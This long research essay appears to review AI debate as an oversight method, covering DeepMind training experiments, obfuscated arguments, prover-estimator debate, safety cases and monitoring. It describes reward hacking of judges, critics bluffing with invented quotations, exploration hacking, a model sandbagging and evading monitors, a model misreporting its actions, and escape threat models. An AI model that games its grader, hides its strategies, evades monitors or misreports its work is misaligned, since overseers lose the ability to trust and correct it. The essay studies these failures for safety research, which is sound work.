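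Debate's advantage over AI feedback grew as training went on, which fits the view that debate came too early. But part of debate's stability may come from slower training. To keep the two roles stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) to a quarter of its usual value and used only half of each batch to train the proposer's solutions. A model that learns more slowly also takes longer to learn to exploit its judge. The three AI feedback runs differed only in their random seed, so they can't show how long AI feedback would have held its peak if it had trained as slowly as debate. Slower learning doesn't obviously explain why debate's peak was higher, and debate's accuracy levelled off by about 40% of the way through training and didn't decline afterwards. Still, an AI feedback run at the lower learning rate would be a simple and valuable check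 on how much slower training contributed to debate's stability.

### How the critic exploits the judge

Debate reduced reward hacking by the proposer but allowed it by the critic. In early runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks, the judge rated them as stronger because they were longer, and the critic won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. They fixed this by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and all three limits gave similar results.

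*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) concludes that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless developers restrict the players. It calls debate training promising but describes preventing exploitation of the judge as an open challenge. This gives some support to the view that debate failed, because a laboratory that tried debate without limiting the critic would have seen its model get worse and could reasonably have given up.

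The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before choosing its attack, whereas the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack. Telling the critic to be honest doesn't remove this advantage. In some runs, the critic was told to confirm correct solutions, and in others to make the strongest case against every solution. It learned the same behaviour either way, and it conceded often at first but rarely by the end. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems.

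Kenton and colleagues don't think the critic has to be honest. They compare it to a lawyer who argues a case regardless of the truth. Only the proposer's opening answers matter after training, so a dishonest critic is harmless as long as correct solutions still do better against it than wrong ones. The word limit is a bigger worry because it restricts useful critiques as well as bluster. A critic can explain a slip in a competition problem in 150 words, but may need far more to explain a subtle mistake in a long proof.

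Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem for itself. With AI feedback, the model exploited this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's verdicts, and letting the proposer reply to the critic slowed it further. With both, the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a critic alone. The reply had not helped with the normal judge, so it was useful only when the judge had more room to improve.

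In the debates that produced this improvement, the critic bluffed and invented quotations from the solution, and the proposer answered with capital letters and accusations. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without the proposer's reply. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative point in favour of longer debates, but say the debaters' behaviour was not what they had hoped for.

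In another test, the proposer was told to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction and it reached about the same peak accuracy as before. The same was broadly true with AI feedback, so this is mostly evidence that rewards are stronger than instructions. The test was also mild, because solving the problem was the easiest way to win, and a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

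### What debate training costs

Debate needed more training steps to reach its peak, partly because of the lower learning rate and the divided batches. Each step also involves writing critiques and having the judge read them. Using one model for both roles halves the memory that separate models would need, but learning one role may interfere with learning the other. Kenton and colleagues add that debate makes the software more complex and reinforcement learning harder in general.

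The experiment compared debate with the same judge working alone, but not with a better judge that a laboratory could have bought with the money spent on the critic. That missing comparison matters most to the view that simpler methods work better. Wells and colleagues' runs with an equal judge suggest that a good enough judge can make the critic unnecessary, at least on problems that are easy for the judge.

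### Whether the critic has to learn

A laboratory could avoid many of these costs by training only the proposer and prompting a fixed model to write the critiques. The evidence on whether this works is contradictory. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, fixed critics did no better than AI feedback and sometimes did worse. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment imitated training by selecting among existing answers and critiques, and found that a fixed critic brought most of the benefit and that strengthening the critic added nothing measurable.

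Both findings are tentative. DeepMind reports its result in a brief remark about preliminary runs, and Arcadia Alignment says its results are not conclusive. The questions Arcadia used may have been too easy for a stronger critic to make a difference.

The two findings could also both be right, because the DeepMind proposer had far more opportunity to learn tricks. Selection can only pick from answers the model already gives, whereas long training can produce behaviour the model almost never showed at the start. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model under enough pressure will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, which would include a fixed judge with a fixed critic.

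Tricks also spread easily from one question to another, which Arcadia Alignment's method can't capture. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, reward hacking developed faster. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific to each problem.

A fixed critic may also fall behind the proposer in ability. Arcadia Alignment's proposer and critic were the same model and neither changed, so they stayed evenly matched. The DeepMind proposer improved during training, so a critic that could judge its early solutions might not have understood its later ones. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a fixed critic might never have met that condition.

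Experiments outside debate mostly favour training the critic. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trained agents in simulated environments using written critiques, and final performance was lower when the critic was frozen. In two of the environments, the full method performed similarly to ordinary reinforcement learning at first and pulled ahead mainly in the middle and later stages. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) alternately updates the critic and the model it advises, on the grounds that advice that helps an early version of a model can be redundant for a stronger one. This evidence is indirect, because these critics help a model revise its work and don't argue before a judge.

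*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to debate. A critic names one thing that is probably wrong with a model's answer, such as a false statement in a biography, and an outside checker looks it up. The critic is rewarded if the checker confirms the fault, and otherwise the model that wrote the answer is. On eight-sentence biographies, 88.9% of that model's factual claims were correct, compared with 86.7% for a method that checked every claim, and training needed 5.7 times fewer checks. Critics that kept training were also more effective than fixed ones. However, the checker consults evidence instead of weighing arguments, so training a critic to win is less risky here than in debate, where a false objection can persuade the judge.

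Another DeepMind test shows that a critic can learn to identify wrong solutions and still struggle to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, using the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it made slow progress when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or its verdict was hard to change.

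One experiment that changed only the critic could settle most of this. Every run would use the same problems, judge, starting model and learning rate, and the proposer would get the same amount of training.

| Critic | Keeps up with the proposer's ability | Learns from the judge's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None (AI feedback) | – | – |
| Copy of the starting model, never updated | No | No |
| Critic from a finished debate run, then frozen | No | Only beforehand |
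| Fresh copy of the current proposer, prompted to criticise | Yes | No |
| Critic trained alongside the proposer | Yes | Yes |

Each version would need several runs that continue well past the point where accuracy declines with AI feedback. If fresh copies of the proposer did as well as the trained critic, the critic would only need to match the proposer's ability, and a laboratory could leave out the contest that leads the critic to exploit the judge. If the frozen critic from a finished run did as well, a laboratory could train one critic and reuse it. The DeepMind critic seems to have stopped improving about a quarter of the way through training, which gives some reason to expect this result. But if only the trained critic prevented the decline, debate would have an advantage that prompting can't provide. In at least some runs, the trained critic should have its own copy of the weights,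 to separate the effect of better criticism from the side effects of sharing a model.

### What mathematics with known answers cannot show

Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because an answer key let them measure reward hacking exactly. But debate is meant for tasks without an answer key, and those tasks may differ in important ways.

If a critic says that a step in a mathematical argument is wrong, the judge can often check by working through the step. But the judge can't settle by calculation whether a research plan is unoriginal or a summary has the wrong emphasis, so plausible but empty objections might work much better in those cases.

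The accuracy figures also measure only the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number by a bad argument counted as a success. The judge likewise had to rule on the final answer, so even when the critic exposed a real flaw in the reasoning, the judge still had to work out whether the answer was right anyway. This was harder than finding a faulty step, and debate might do better on tasks where the reasoning itself matters.

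Kenton and colleagues plan to try tasks without clear answers next. They suggest training with small models and using the verdicts of a more powerful judge, kept out of the training, in place of known answers. This would reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge but not those that fool both, so experts would still have to grade some of the answers.

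## Whether debate would still work with far stronger debaters

If debate came too early, it should work once models regularly give answers that people can't check. By then the debaters may be far more capable than those in any experiment so far, while human judges will be no better than they are today. If debate fails under those conditions, laboratories lost nothing by leaving it out, even if models now do tasks that are hard to check.

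Debate can fail if the judge is weak. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the model exploited it faster, though a critic slowed the exploitation. Debate can also fail when the judge is careful and the critic is as capable as its opponent, if the critic can detect that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

This problem first became clear in debates between people. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. Dishonest debaters used several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning helped. To prevent this, the researchers added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know which part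 of the argument later came under dispute. They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments.

Suppose a proposer defends a false answer with a 100-step argument in which only one step is false. The critic knows that the answer is wrong, perhaps from experience with thousands of similar problems, but neither debater can tell which step is false. The judge has time to check only one step. If the critic picks that step at random, it has a 1% chance of exposing the flaw.

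Now suppose the proposer has a sound argument of 100 true steps, and a dishonest critic claims that it contains a mistake. The judge checks a step and again finds it correct. If the judge began by thinking sound and flawed arguments equally likely, the debate raises the chance that this one is sound only from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.99), or about 50.3%.

The judge can't solve this with a stricter or more lenient rule. Accepting every argument in which the critic has found no flaw would teach models to write long false arguments, while rejecting them would punish honest proposers whenever the truth took many steps to establish. The judge would have to check 50 of the 100 steps to have an even chance of finding the false one. Barnes and Christiano point out that a laboratory able to check that many steps hardly needs a debate. It could have both debaters write out their full arguments and use a model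 to look for flaws.

The prime-counting example from 2018 avoids this problem only because the critic can identify which half of the range contains the false count. Barnes and Christiano describe a case where it couldn't. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has been able to find. A dishonest debater says that it has none, and splits this into the claims that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can prove that factors exist, so at least one of these claims must be false. But a debater who could always identify the false one could use the same skill to find the factors.

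They don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than showing that they exist. Their physics examples were harder to dismiss. As far as they could tell, they could build a misleading argument for every question they had been studying, and the only easy way to find the flaw was to check every step.

Building such an argument doesn't take great skill. The dishonest debater starts with the answer it has to defend and looks for a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The claim must help prove the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the debater collects five such claims independently, the chance that all five are true is about 1 in 32. The debater therefore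 probably has at least one false claim to build on, and it doesn't need to know which.

### Why more capable models may not help

A more capable critic will find mistakes that today's critics miss. But when both debaters are copies of one model, the proposer improves too and can write longer and more technical arguments. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one mistake, checking one step at random finds the mistake one time in 1,000.

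The problem may also grow as models learn more. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by learning patterns in data. An experienced doctor may be rightly confident in a diagnosis without being able to prove it in small steps the patient can check. An honest debater in that position has to construct an argument unlike the reasoning that convinced it, and its intuitions may not help it find a mistake in an opponent's argument. If more capable models rely more on concepts that people lack, the gap between what they know and what they can demonstrate will widen.

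In complexity theory, debaters with unlimited computing power and cross-examination can settle any question in a class called NEXP, where even writing out the full argument may take impossibly long. If the honest debater has realistic limits, Barnes and Christiano think that judges can trust only conclusions in MA, a much smaller class where somebody can write down a proof short enough for a quick randomised check.

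Even then, debate would have many uses. A laboratory could use it for arguments too long for a person to check unaided, provided they were small compared with the computation spent on training. It could also use debate for arguments that stay correct unless they contain many mistakes, since random checks can detect mistakes when there are many. But Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions fit neither description.

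### When the critic can redo the work

The doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) deals with part of this by limiting the work an honest debater has to do. In the simplest case, both debaters can answer the question by following the same fixed procedure. Suppose the 100 steps are lines of a long calculation. The critic does the calculation itself, compares its lines with the proposer's, and points to the first line that differs. The judge checks only that line, so the critic does about 100 steps of work and the judge does one.

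A dishonest proposer can't hide a mistake here, however much computing power it has, because the critic only needs the correct version of each line and doesn't have to search through an unfamiliar argument.

The protection depends on whether the honest debater can reach the answer by a procedure whose steps the judge can check. Bookkeeping questions meet this condition, and many programming questions might. Judging whether a research idea is worth pursuing probably doesn't meet it, since an expert's confidence may rest on having seen many ideas succeed and fail. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't solve these cases, which are close to the tasks for which laboratories would most want debate.

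### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, a newer design, the critic does not have to find the false step. Buhl and colleagues based their safety argument on this design. As in the game that Guan and Hou trained models on, the proposer (or prover) splits its answer into smaller claims, and the critic (or estimator) gives each one a probability. The debate can then move to a claim the two sides disagree on, which they can split further.

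In the flawed argument with 100 steps, the critic can say that each step is 99% likely to be true. If the steps were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the proposer has not established its answer. To do better, the proposer must find a step whose probability the critic has misjudged. But the proposer doesn't know where the false step is either, so whichever step it picks has a 99% chance of being true, as the critic said. The proposer gains nothing from its ignorance, whereas under the older rules it would have won.

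The difficulty comes when the argument is sound. The proposer knows that all 100 steps are true, but a doubtful critic still gives each one a 99% chance of being true, so the overall probability is again 37%. The proposer can object that 99% is too low, but the judge would then have to distinguish a certain claim from an almost certain one. Barnes and Christiano had run into this problem with human debaters. In their examples of honest arguments, the largest disagreement over any single final step was between about 100% and 96%. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask.

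Prover-estimator debate therefore assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't change the conclusion. An argument that depends on every step in a long chain is unstable, but one with a lot of independent support can be stable. Suppose nine independent measurements each have a 90% chance of being right, and the conclusion holds if most of them are. The conclusion is then 99.91% likely, and would still be 99.86% likely if each measurement had only an 89% chance of being right.

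Buhl and colleagues say that the protocol returns no answer when a question is unstable, so instability needn't lead to false answers. They acknowledge that the protocol isn't very useful if a large share of important questions are unstable. I think this is a serious commercial weakness. AI feedback always produces a score, even if a bad one, and a laboratory will make little progress with a reward that is missing for much of its research work. Long proofs are a concern because one wrong step can invalidate them.

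Irving adds in online comments that the first player must also know how to answer the claims correctly. Without this requirement, he points out, a mathematician could rewrite a problem in a form that always had lots of independent evidence, and so formally achieve stability. The rewritten claims would be no use in a real debate if the proposer couldn't tell which of them were true. The requirement also means the protocol can bring out what a model already knows, but can't help with a question the model has no way to answer.

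The theory doesn't establish whether training would find the honest strategy. Buhl and colleagues ask for a proof that the critic needs only a polynomial factor more computation than the proposer. Complexity theory counts that as efficient, but the factor could be 1,000, and no laboratory could pay for that much computation. They also cite a result that computers can solve some simple games of this kind quickly, but call it weak evidence because their own game isn't one of them. Guan and Hou's failure with very small models is a bad sign, but not decisive.

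The more encouraging training results don't show whether debate would work with far stronger debaters either, because they come from competition problems, which leave little room for long, obfuscated arguments. Irving thinks that experiments on scalable oversight have been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, and he hopes to see more studies with human participants and datasets designed to provoke them. Until someone runs such studies, the absence of obfuscated arguments from published experiments isn't much reassurance.

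### What a company would have to prove

Buhl and colleagues' safety case sketch sets out what a company relying on debate would have to show, beyond having a good protocol, before it could trust an AI research agent.

In their setting, the agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, and the agent runs for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, then sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. A second copy of the model gives staff advice but can't run code.

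The company first has to show that training has taught the model to play the debate game well, meaning that it has reached an approximate equilibrium where neither debater could get much more reward by changing its behaviour. Buhl and colleagues see exploration hacking as the greatest obstacle. In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids trying a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For instance, a critic might hold back a strong objection that it didn't want people to learn of. The judge would see a normal debate and reward the best argument it heard.

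Nobody yet knows how to rule out that debaters are avoiding their best strategies during training. One suggestion is to freeze one debater, train the other further against it, and see whether the frozen debater's reward falls. A large fall would suggest that training had stopped before the debaters were using their best strategies. Another is to draw many answers from a trusted model and use the best of them to estimate how much reward the debaters should be earning. That seems harder with a debater much more capable than any trusted model, because the trusted model may never find the strategy the debater is avoiding.

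The company must then show that a model playing the game well gives mostly correct answers. It can't simply check the answers, so Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that follows every argument and counterargument to its end and asks a simulated human judge about each one. They hypothesise that this process would give correct answers, but it would take far too much computation to run. Debate is supposed to reach the same results by following a single line of argument, much as one game between strong Go players is evidence of which moves were best.

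Debate could depart from this imaginary process mainly through obfuscated arguments, and the process itself might also be wrong. Some truths may have no convincing step-by-step argument. A dishonest debater could use one word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who saw only one part wouldn't notice. Cross-examination would help, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. Buhl and colleagues hope that a future protocol will combine the two.

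Debate also depends on the quality of human judgement. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones won't, because debaters can learn to exploit them. If judges wrongly favour a certain kind of statistical argument, a stronger debater would be better at steering debates towards it, so a bias that caused few errors with today's models could cause many later. Companies can compare judges with known answers in mathematics, but judges who are reliable there may not be reliable elsewhere. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. One of their ideas is to let debaters block kinds of claim that people tend to get wrong.

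### Why the argument covers only low stakes

For the rest of the safety case, the company has to show that the model's error rate won't rise much during deployment and that the errors it still makes can't add up to a disaster. To keep the error rate down, the company would continue debate training after release, running debates on every answer and action and updating the model regularly.

This works only where a few bad decisions can't do much damage before the next update. Buhl and colleagues take a formal version of this condition from Christiano. If ρ is the most that a single decision can cost and k is the number of decisions between updates, then ρk must be small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect training objective, the total loss after T decisions, compared with an aligned system, is at most of order

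ρk√T.

A hundred times as many decisions would therefore raise this limit only tenfold, and the average loss per decision would shrink over time. But the formula provides no reassurance if one decision could be catastrophic, because ρ would then be enormous.

Buhl and colleagues deliberately assume the worst about the errors that remain, treating each one as if a hostile model had chosen it to do as much harm as possible. In an invented example, an agent takes 2,000 actions between updates, and 1% of them, or 20, are bad. The company must show that 20 coordinated actions aren't enough to falsify important research, smuggle out malicious code or let the agent escape. If ten would be enough, the safety case fails, even though debate has made the agent 99% reliable.

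The finished paper gets a stricter check, in which a version of the model debates the paper several times and the company uses it only if it passes every time. If a false paper had a 30% chance of surviving each debate, and the debates were independent, it would survive all five of five debates only about 0.24% of the time. This calculation would not hold for an obfuscated argument, because a flaw that neither debater can find in the first debate will probably survive the fifth as well.

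Buhl and colleagues offer only early ideas for extending the argument to high-stakes settings, where a company couldn't wait to correct mistakes until after they happened. It would need to know in advance that a model that behaved well in training would also behave well in use, which is much harder to show.

They also assume that the model is only slightly superhuman. This lets them set aside the possibility that the model could manipulate its own training, and makes it more plausible that an isolated model couldn't do much harm by persuading staff. So even a complete version of their safety case would not show that debate works when the debaters are far more capable than their judge.

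The view that debate came too early could be right despite this limit. Debate would be useful if it worked for the first few generations of models whose research people can't reliably grade, especially if those models helped develop a better method for their successors. But if capabilities jump quickly from the level of a good researcher to something far higher, debate might not be useful for long, because it could go from unnecessary to inadequate within about a year.

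### How hard the people closest to it think the problem is

In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligent AI, for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. gustaf published a record of the exchange, *Transcript* (2026), on the forum LessWrong that November. The two debaters began by taking turns stating beliefs the other might reject, and each raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly he disagreed.

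Yudkowsky began by saying he expects superalignment, the problem of making superhuman AI safe, to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, so a better protocol alone would not answer it. Somebody would still have to run the protocol correctly, notice when its assumptions failed, and stop if they did. The safety case sketch depends on this competence throughout. A company that rushed its exploration checks, or updated its model too rarely, would lose the protection even if every theorem were true.

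Irving disagrees, but he doesn't think the problem is nearly solved. Reed, who interviewed him in June, reports that he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, and that nobody has a strong argument that the companies' plans will survive it. Resolution, his new nonprofit, said in its launch post that alignment "is not on track". Its founders describe their research as a set of bets "all of which could fail", and know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed. Irving, one of debate's inventors, is therefore treating it as one bet among several.

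Resolution brings together researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. It plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. The founders first sought $100 million to $150 million, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reports that they have since raised $160 million from Coefficient Giving. That is a lot of money for alignment theory, though debate will get only part of it.

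The founders want guarantees that a training method such as debate will make unsafe behaviour tolerably rare, given enough training and data. They hope to prove this under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. They don't expect to prove it for neural networks themselves. The further real training departs from the assumptions, the less useful the proof will be. For example, a proof about models that explore every strategy gives little assurance about a model that avoids some of them.

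Resolution's plan does address the part of debate that the older theory neglected. The launch post calls debate "useless" if its safe equilibria exist but practical training can't reach them. Resolution hopes that research on how networks learn will show which equilibria training tends to reach, and at what points developers can best intervene. Research on scalable oversight would then help decide what behaviour to reward at those points.

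The founders intend to automate much of this work with AI agents, because superintelligence may be only a few years away. They will then face a version of the problem they are trying to solve, since they will have to judge research they may not have time to understand. They expect theory to give them a second way, besides experiments, to filter out false progress. But they acknowledge that some mistakes in automated research will be very hard to catch, and they aren't confident that automation will work in time, even if the models are trying to help.

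## Which developments should make laboratories reconsider debate

A laboratory can decide what would change its mind about debate without first settling why it left debate out. It needs measurements that could either support using debate or count against it.

| What to measure | Favours debate | Counts against debate | Who can see it | Late 2026 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness on questions with held-back answers, during training | Falls while reward rises, even after repairs to the grader | Keeps rising with reward | Developer, evaluators with access to training | Decline known from experiments, not from released models | High |
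| The best judge's error rate on the newest model's answers | Rises with each model | Stays level or falls | Developer, evaluators with access to training | Unknown outside the companies | High |
| How well monitors detect misbehaviour from written reasoning | Falls | Holds | Developer, partly the public | Falling at OpenAI | Low |
| Share of valuable training tasks that a program can grade | Stays low | Grows | Developer | Growing in mathematics | Medium |
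| Debate's gains at a second laboratory and without an answer key | Repeat | Disappear | Anyone who runs the experiment | One laboratory, mathematics only | High |
| Accuracy when critics have no word limit | Holds | Falls as persuasion outgrows accuracy | Anyone who runs the experiment | Collapsed in early runs | High |
| Trained critic against fixed critic | Trained critic does better | No difference | Anyone who runs the experiment | Conflicting results | High |
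| Verdicts on long arguments with a hidden flaw | Judge rejects false ones and accepts sound ones | Judge can't tell them apart | Anyone with suitable questions | Open | High for safety uses |
| Debate against a better judge at equal cost | Debate does better | Better judge does as well | Anyone who runs the experiment | Open | Highest |
| Evidence that developers must produce before training | Must show that graders were right | Containment and monitoring are enough | The public | OpenAI has introduced safety cases | Low for now |

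### When the grader stops tracking the truth

A laboratory can look for reward hacking by mixing questions with known answers into training and hiding the answers from everyone who works on the grader. If reward rises while correctness falls, the laboratory should try ordinary fixes before adding a debate opponent. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several that OpenAI recommended in September 2026, including cleaning the training data, adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders.

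The need for debate is stronger if the model keeps finding new exploits. A laboratory could record how many training steps pass between each repair and the next exploit. The repairs are working if that number rises, but if it falls, for example from 300 to 100 to 30, staff are not keeping up, and a critic that learns during training might do better.

How fast a judge's accuracy declines during training may matter more than how accurate it is at the start. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, helped by a reply from the proposer, started out worse than the normal judge but declined at a similar rate, and the model trained with it became nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge. A laboratory should therefore worry more about a judge whose accuracy drops from 90% to 75% during a run than about one that stays at 75%, although a weak judge slows learning.

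Shorter explanations from the judge are easy to monitor but unreliable as a warning sign of reward hacking. The judge's explanations got shorter alongside reward hacking in the DeepMind runs with AI feedback, but with the weakened judge they also got shorter in debate.

Laboratories can make the same check from one model to the next. They would give their best judge as much time as is practical in training, then have experts regrade a sample of its verdicts. If its error rate rises over two or three generations, the models are improving faster than the judge's ability to assess them.

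A model misreporting its own work is weak evidence that grading has failed and laboratories need debate, because a developer can compare the report with the log of what the model did. OpenAI caught one such problem before release. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems on why the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra. One reason was that the model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken.

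Outsiders see little of this. Six companies pledged in September to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, whose access can include training data and model checkpoints (copies saved during training). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish a report on whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers. Evaluators could also use this kind of access to study how often graders reward wrong answers.

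Even then, the results might not carry over to other tasks. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that evaluations are informative outside the settings researchers test.

### Reasoning that monitors can't rely on

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of cheating or sabotage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledged that this monitoring had become less reliable. The system card called the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and sometimes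 got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may well behave better, but a model that is harder to monitor could also receive fewer flags for the same behaviour.

A debate judge doesn't need to read the debaters' private reasoning, and in the DeepMind experiment neither the judge nor the opponent saw it. If monitors can no longer rely on a model's private reasoning, its developer has to depend more on judging its output, and debate could help with that. However, OpenAI concluded more broadly that it needs ways to audit models beyond their written reasoning, and debate is only one candidate. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four evaluators, plans to analyse what happens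 inside the models.

Weaker monitoring also makes debate harder to trust, because a model that can underperform undetected could hold back its best strategies in debate training. If monitorability falls further, laboratories should therefore study this behavior, known as exploration hacking, before they rely on debate.

### What safety cases require

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, called for mandatory safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case like those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework.

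*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that several senior managers would review each case and any one of them could veto the run. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases.

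Debate can't yet supply the evidence, because its own safety case still has large gaps. A company might also make a safety case without debate, by arguing that it has isolated the model and would notice misbehaviour in time. OpenAI relies heavily on isolation during training because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

Under one of the September guidelines, a developer whose model turns out to be misaligned should be able to trace where it used the model's output, including any grading. If the model had graded itself, its misalignment would cast doubt on its own rewards. A separate, older judge would avoid that problem, but it would probably become less capable than the model it graded. A laboratory that chose such a judge for this reason would have more use for a critic.

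Outside demand for safeguards may grow. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December, describes a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability, so a company might meet them without debate.

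Demand for debate would be much stronger if a standard required developers to show that they had graded hard-to-check tasks correctly. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, and that body could introduce such a standard.

### What debate still has to show

A second laboratory should repeat the DeepMind experiment with a judge from a different family of models. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and debaters had similar architectures and training, which may not be the case when a human judges a superhuman system. The most important result to reproduce is that accuracy held steady late in training.

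Debate must also work on tasks without an answer key. Arcadia Alignment started with checkable tasks because it thinks a method that fails on them will almost certainly fail on vaguer ones. That reasoning may underestimate debate, since a judge that can work through a problem alone has less need of a critic. Success on checkable tasks isn't conclusive either, since the judge can test objections more easily there.

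Critics need to stay accurate when they are allowed to write longer objections. A laboratory could test this by raising the word limit from 150 to 500 and then removing it, while experts count how many of the objections are valid. Making the rules less adversarial hasn't helped so far. When Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary runs, debate did no better than AI feedback and sometimes did worse.

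Researchers could use formal proof to test a protocol against obfuscated arguments. They would collect long proofs in ordinary language, have a program check formal versions of them, and hide the results from the debaters and the judge. They would count how often the judge accepted a flawed proof and how often it rejected a sound one. Both rates matter because a judge could avoid being fooled by rejecting every long proof. A protocol that kept both rates low as proofs grew from 20 steps to 200 would be a real advance.

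Researchers should run these tests with several gaps in ability between debaters and judge. Elasky and colleagues cite 2025 work by Engels and colleagues that compared debate with three other games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. For a given gap in skill, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in all four games as the other model grew stronger. A good result at one gap is therefore weak evidence that debate will work with the next generation of debaters.

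Laboratories will spend heavily on safety measures they think they need. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computation it monitored. If grading takes up 10% of the cost of a training run and debate makes each grade two and a half times as expensive, the run would cost 15% more. If debate also needed twice as many steps, the increase would be 130%, so slow learning may be a bigger obstacle than the price of critiques.

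### When to give debate up

Formal checking would weaken the case for debate by reducing the number of tasks that need it. Suppose a debate system costs $10 million a year to build and maintain, and a laboratory spends $200 million a year training on hard-to-check tasks. The system adds 5% to that cost. If programs become able to grade nine-tenths of the work, the same $10 million adds 50% to the remaining $20 million. Mathematics is moving towards formal checking, but research judgement isn't yet, so a laboratory should decide whether to use debate separately for each kind of task.

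If judges keep pace with the models they grade, laboratories can drop debate even for tasks that remain hard to check. They need to measure this at the end of training, when reward hacking has had time to develop. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier evidence that larger models are better critics but also produce work that is harder to criticise, so nobody can assume which effect will be larger. If an unaided judge's error rate at the end of training stayed level across three successive models, a laboratory could reasonably stop funding research on debate.

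If a fixed critic performed as well as a trained one, laboratories could rule out debate training but would still have a good reason to use critics. Arcadia Alignment suggests that training the critic may start to help only after the proposer has learned to exploit a fixed one. A tie would therefore be enough reason to give up on trained critics only if it occurred after the proposer had stopped improving.

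The most serious reason to abandon debate would be that stronger debaters become more persuasive without making the judge more accurate. Arcadia Alignment worries that, on questions that are hard to verify, models will become persuasive faster than they become accurate. Suppose stronger debaters raise the judge's approval of correct answers from 70% to 85%, and of wrong answers from 20% to 35%. If half the answers are correct, the average reward rises from 0.45 to 0.60, but the judge is right 75% of the time in both cases. If approval of wrong answers rose to 45% instead, the judge's accuracy would fall to 70%.

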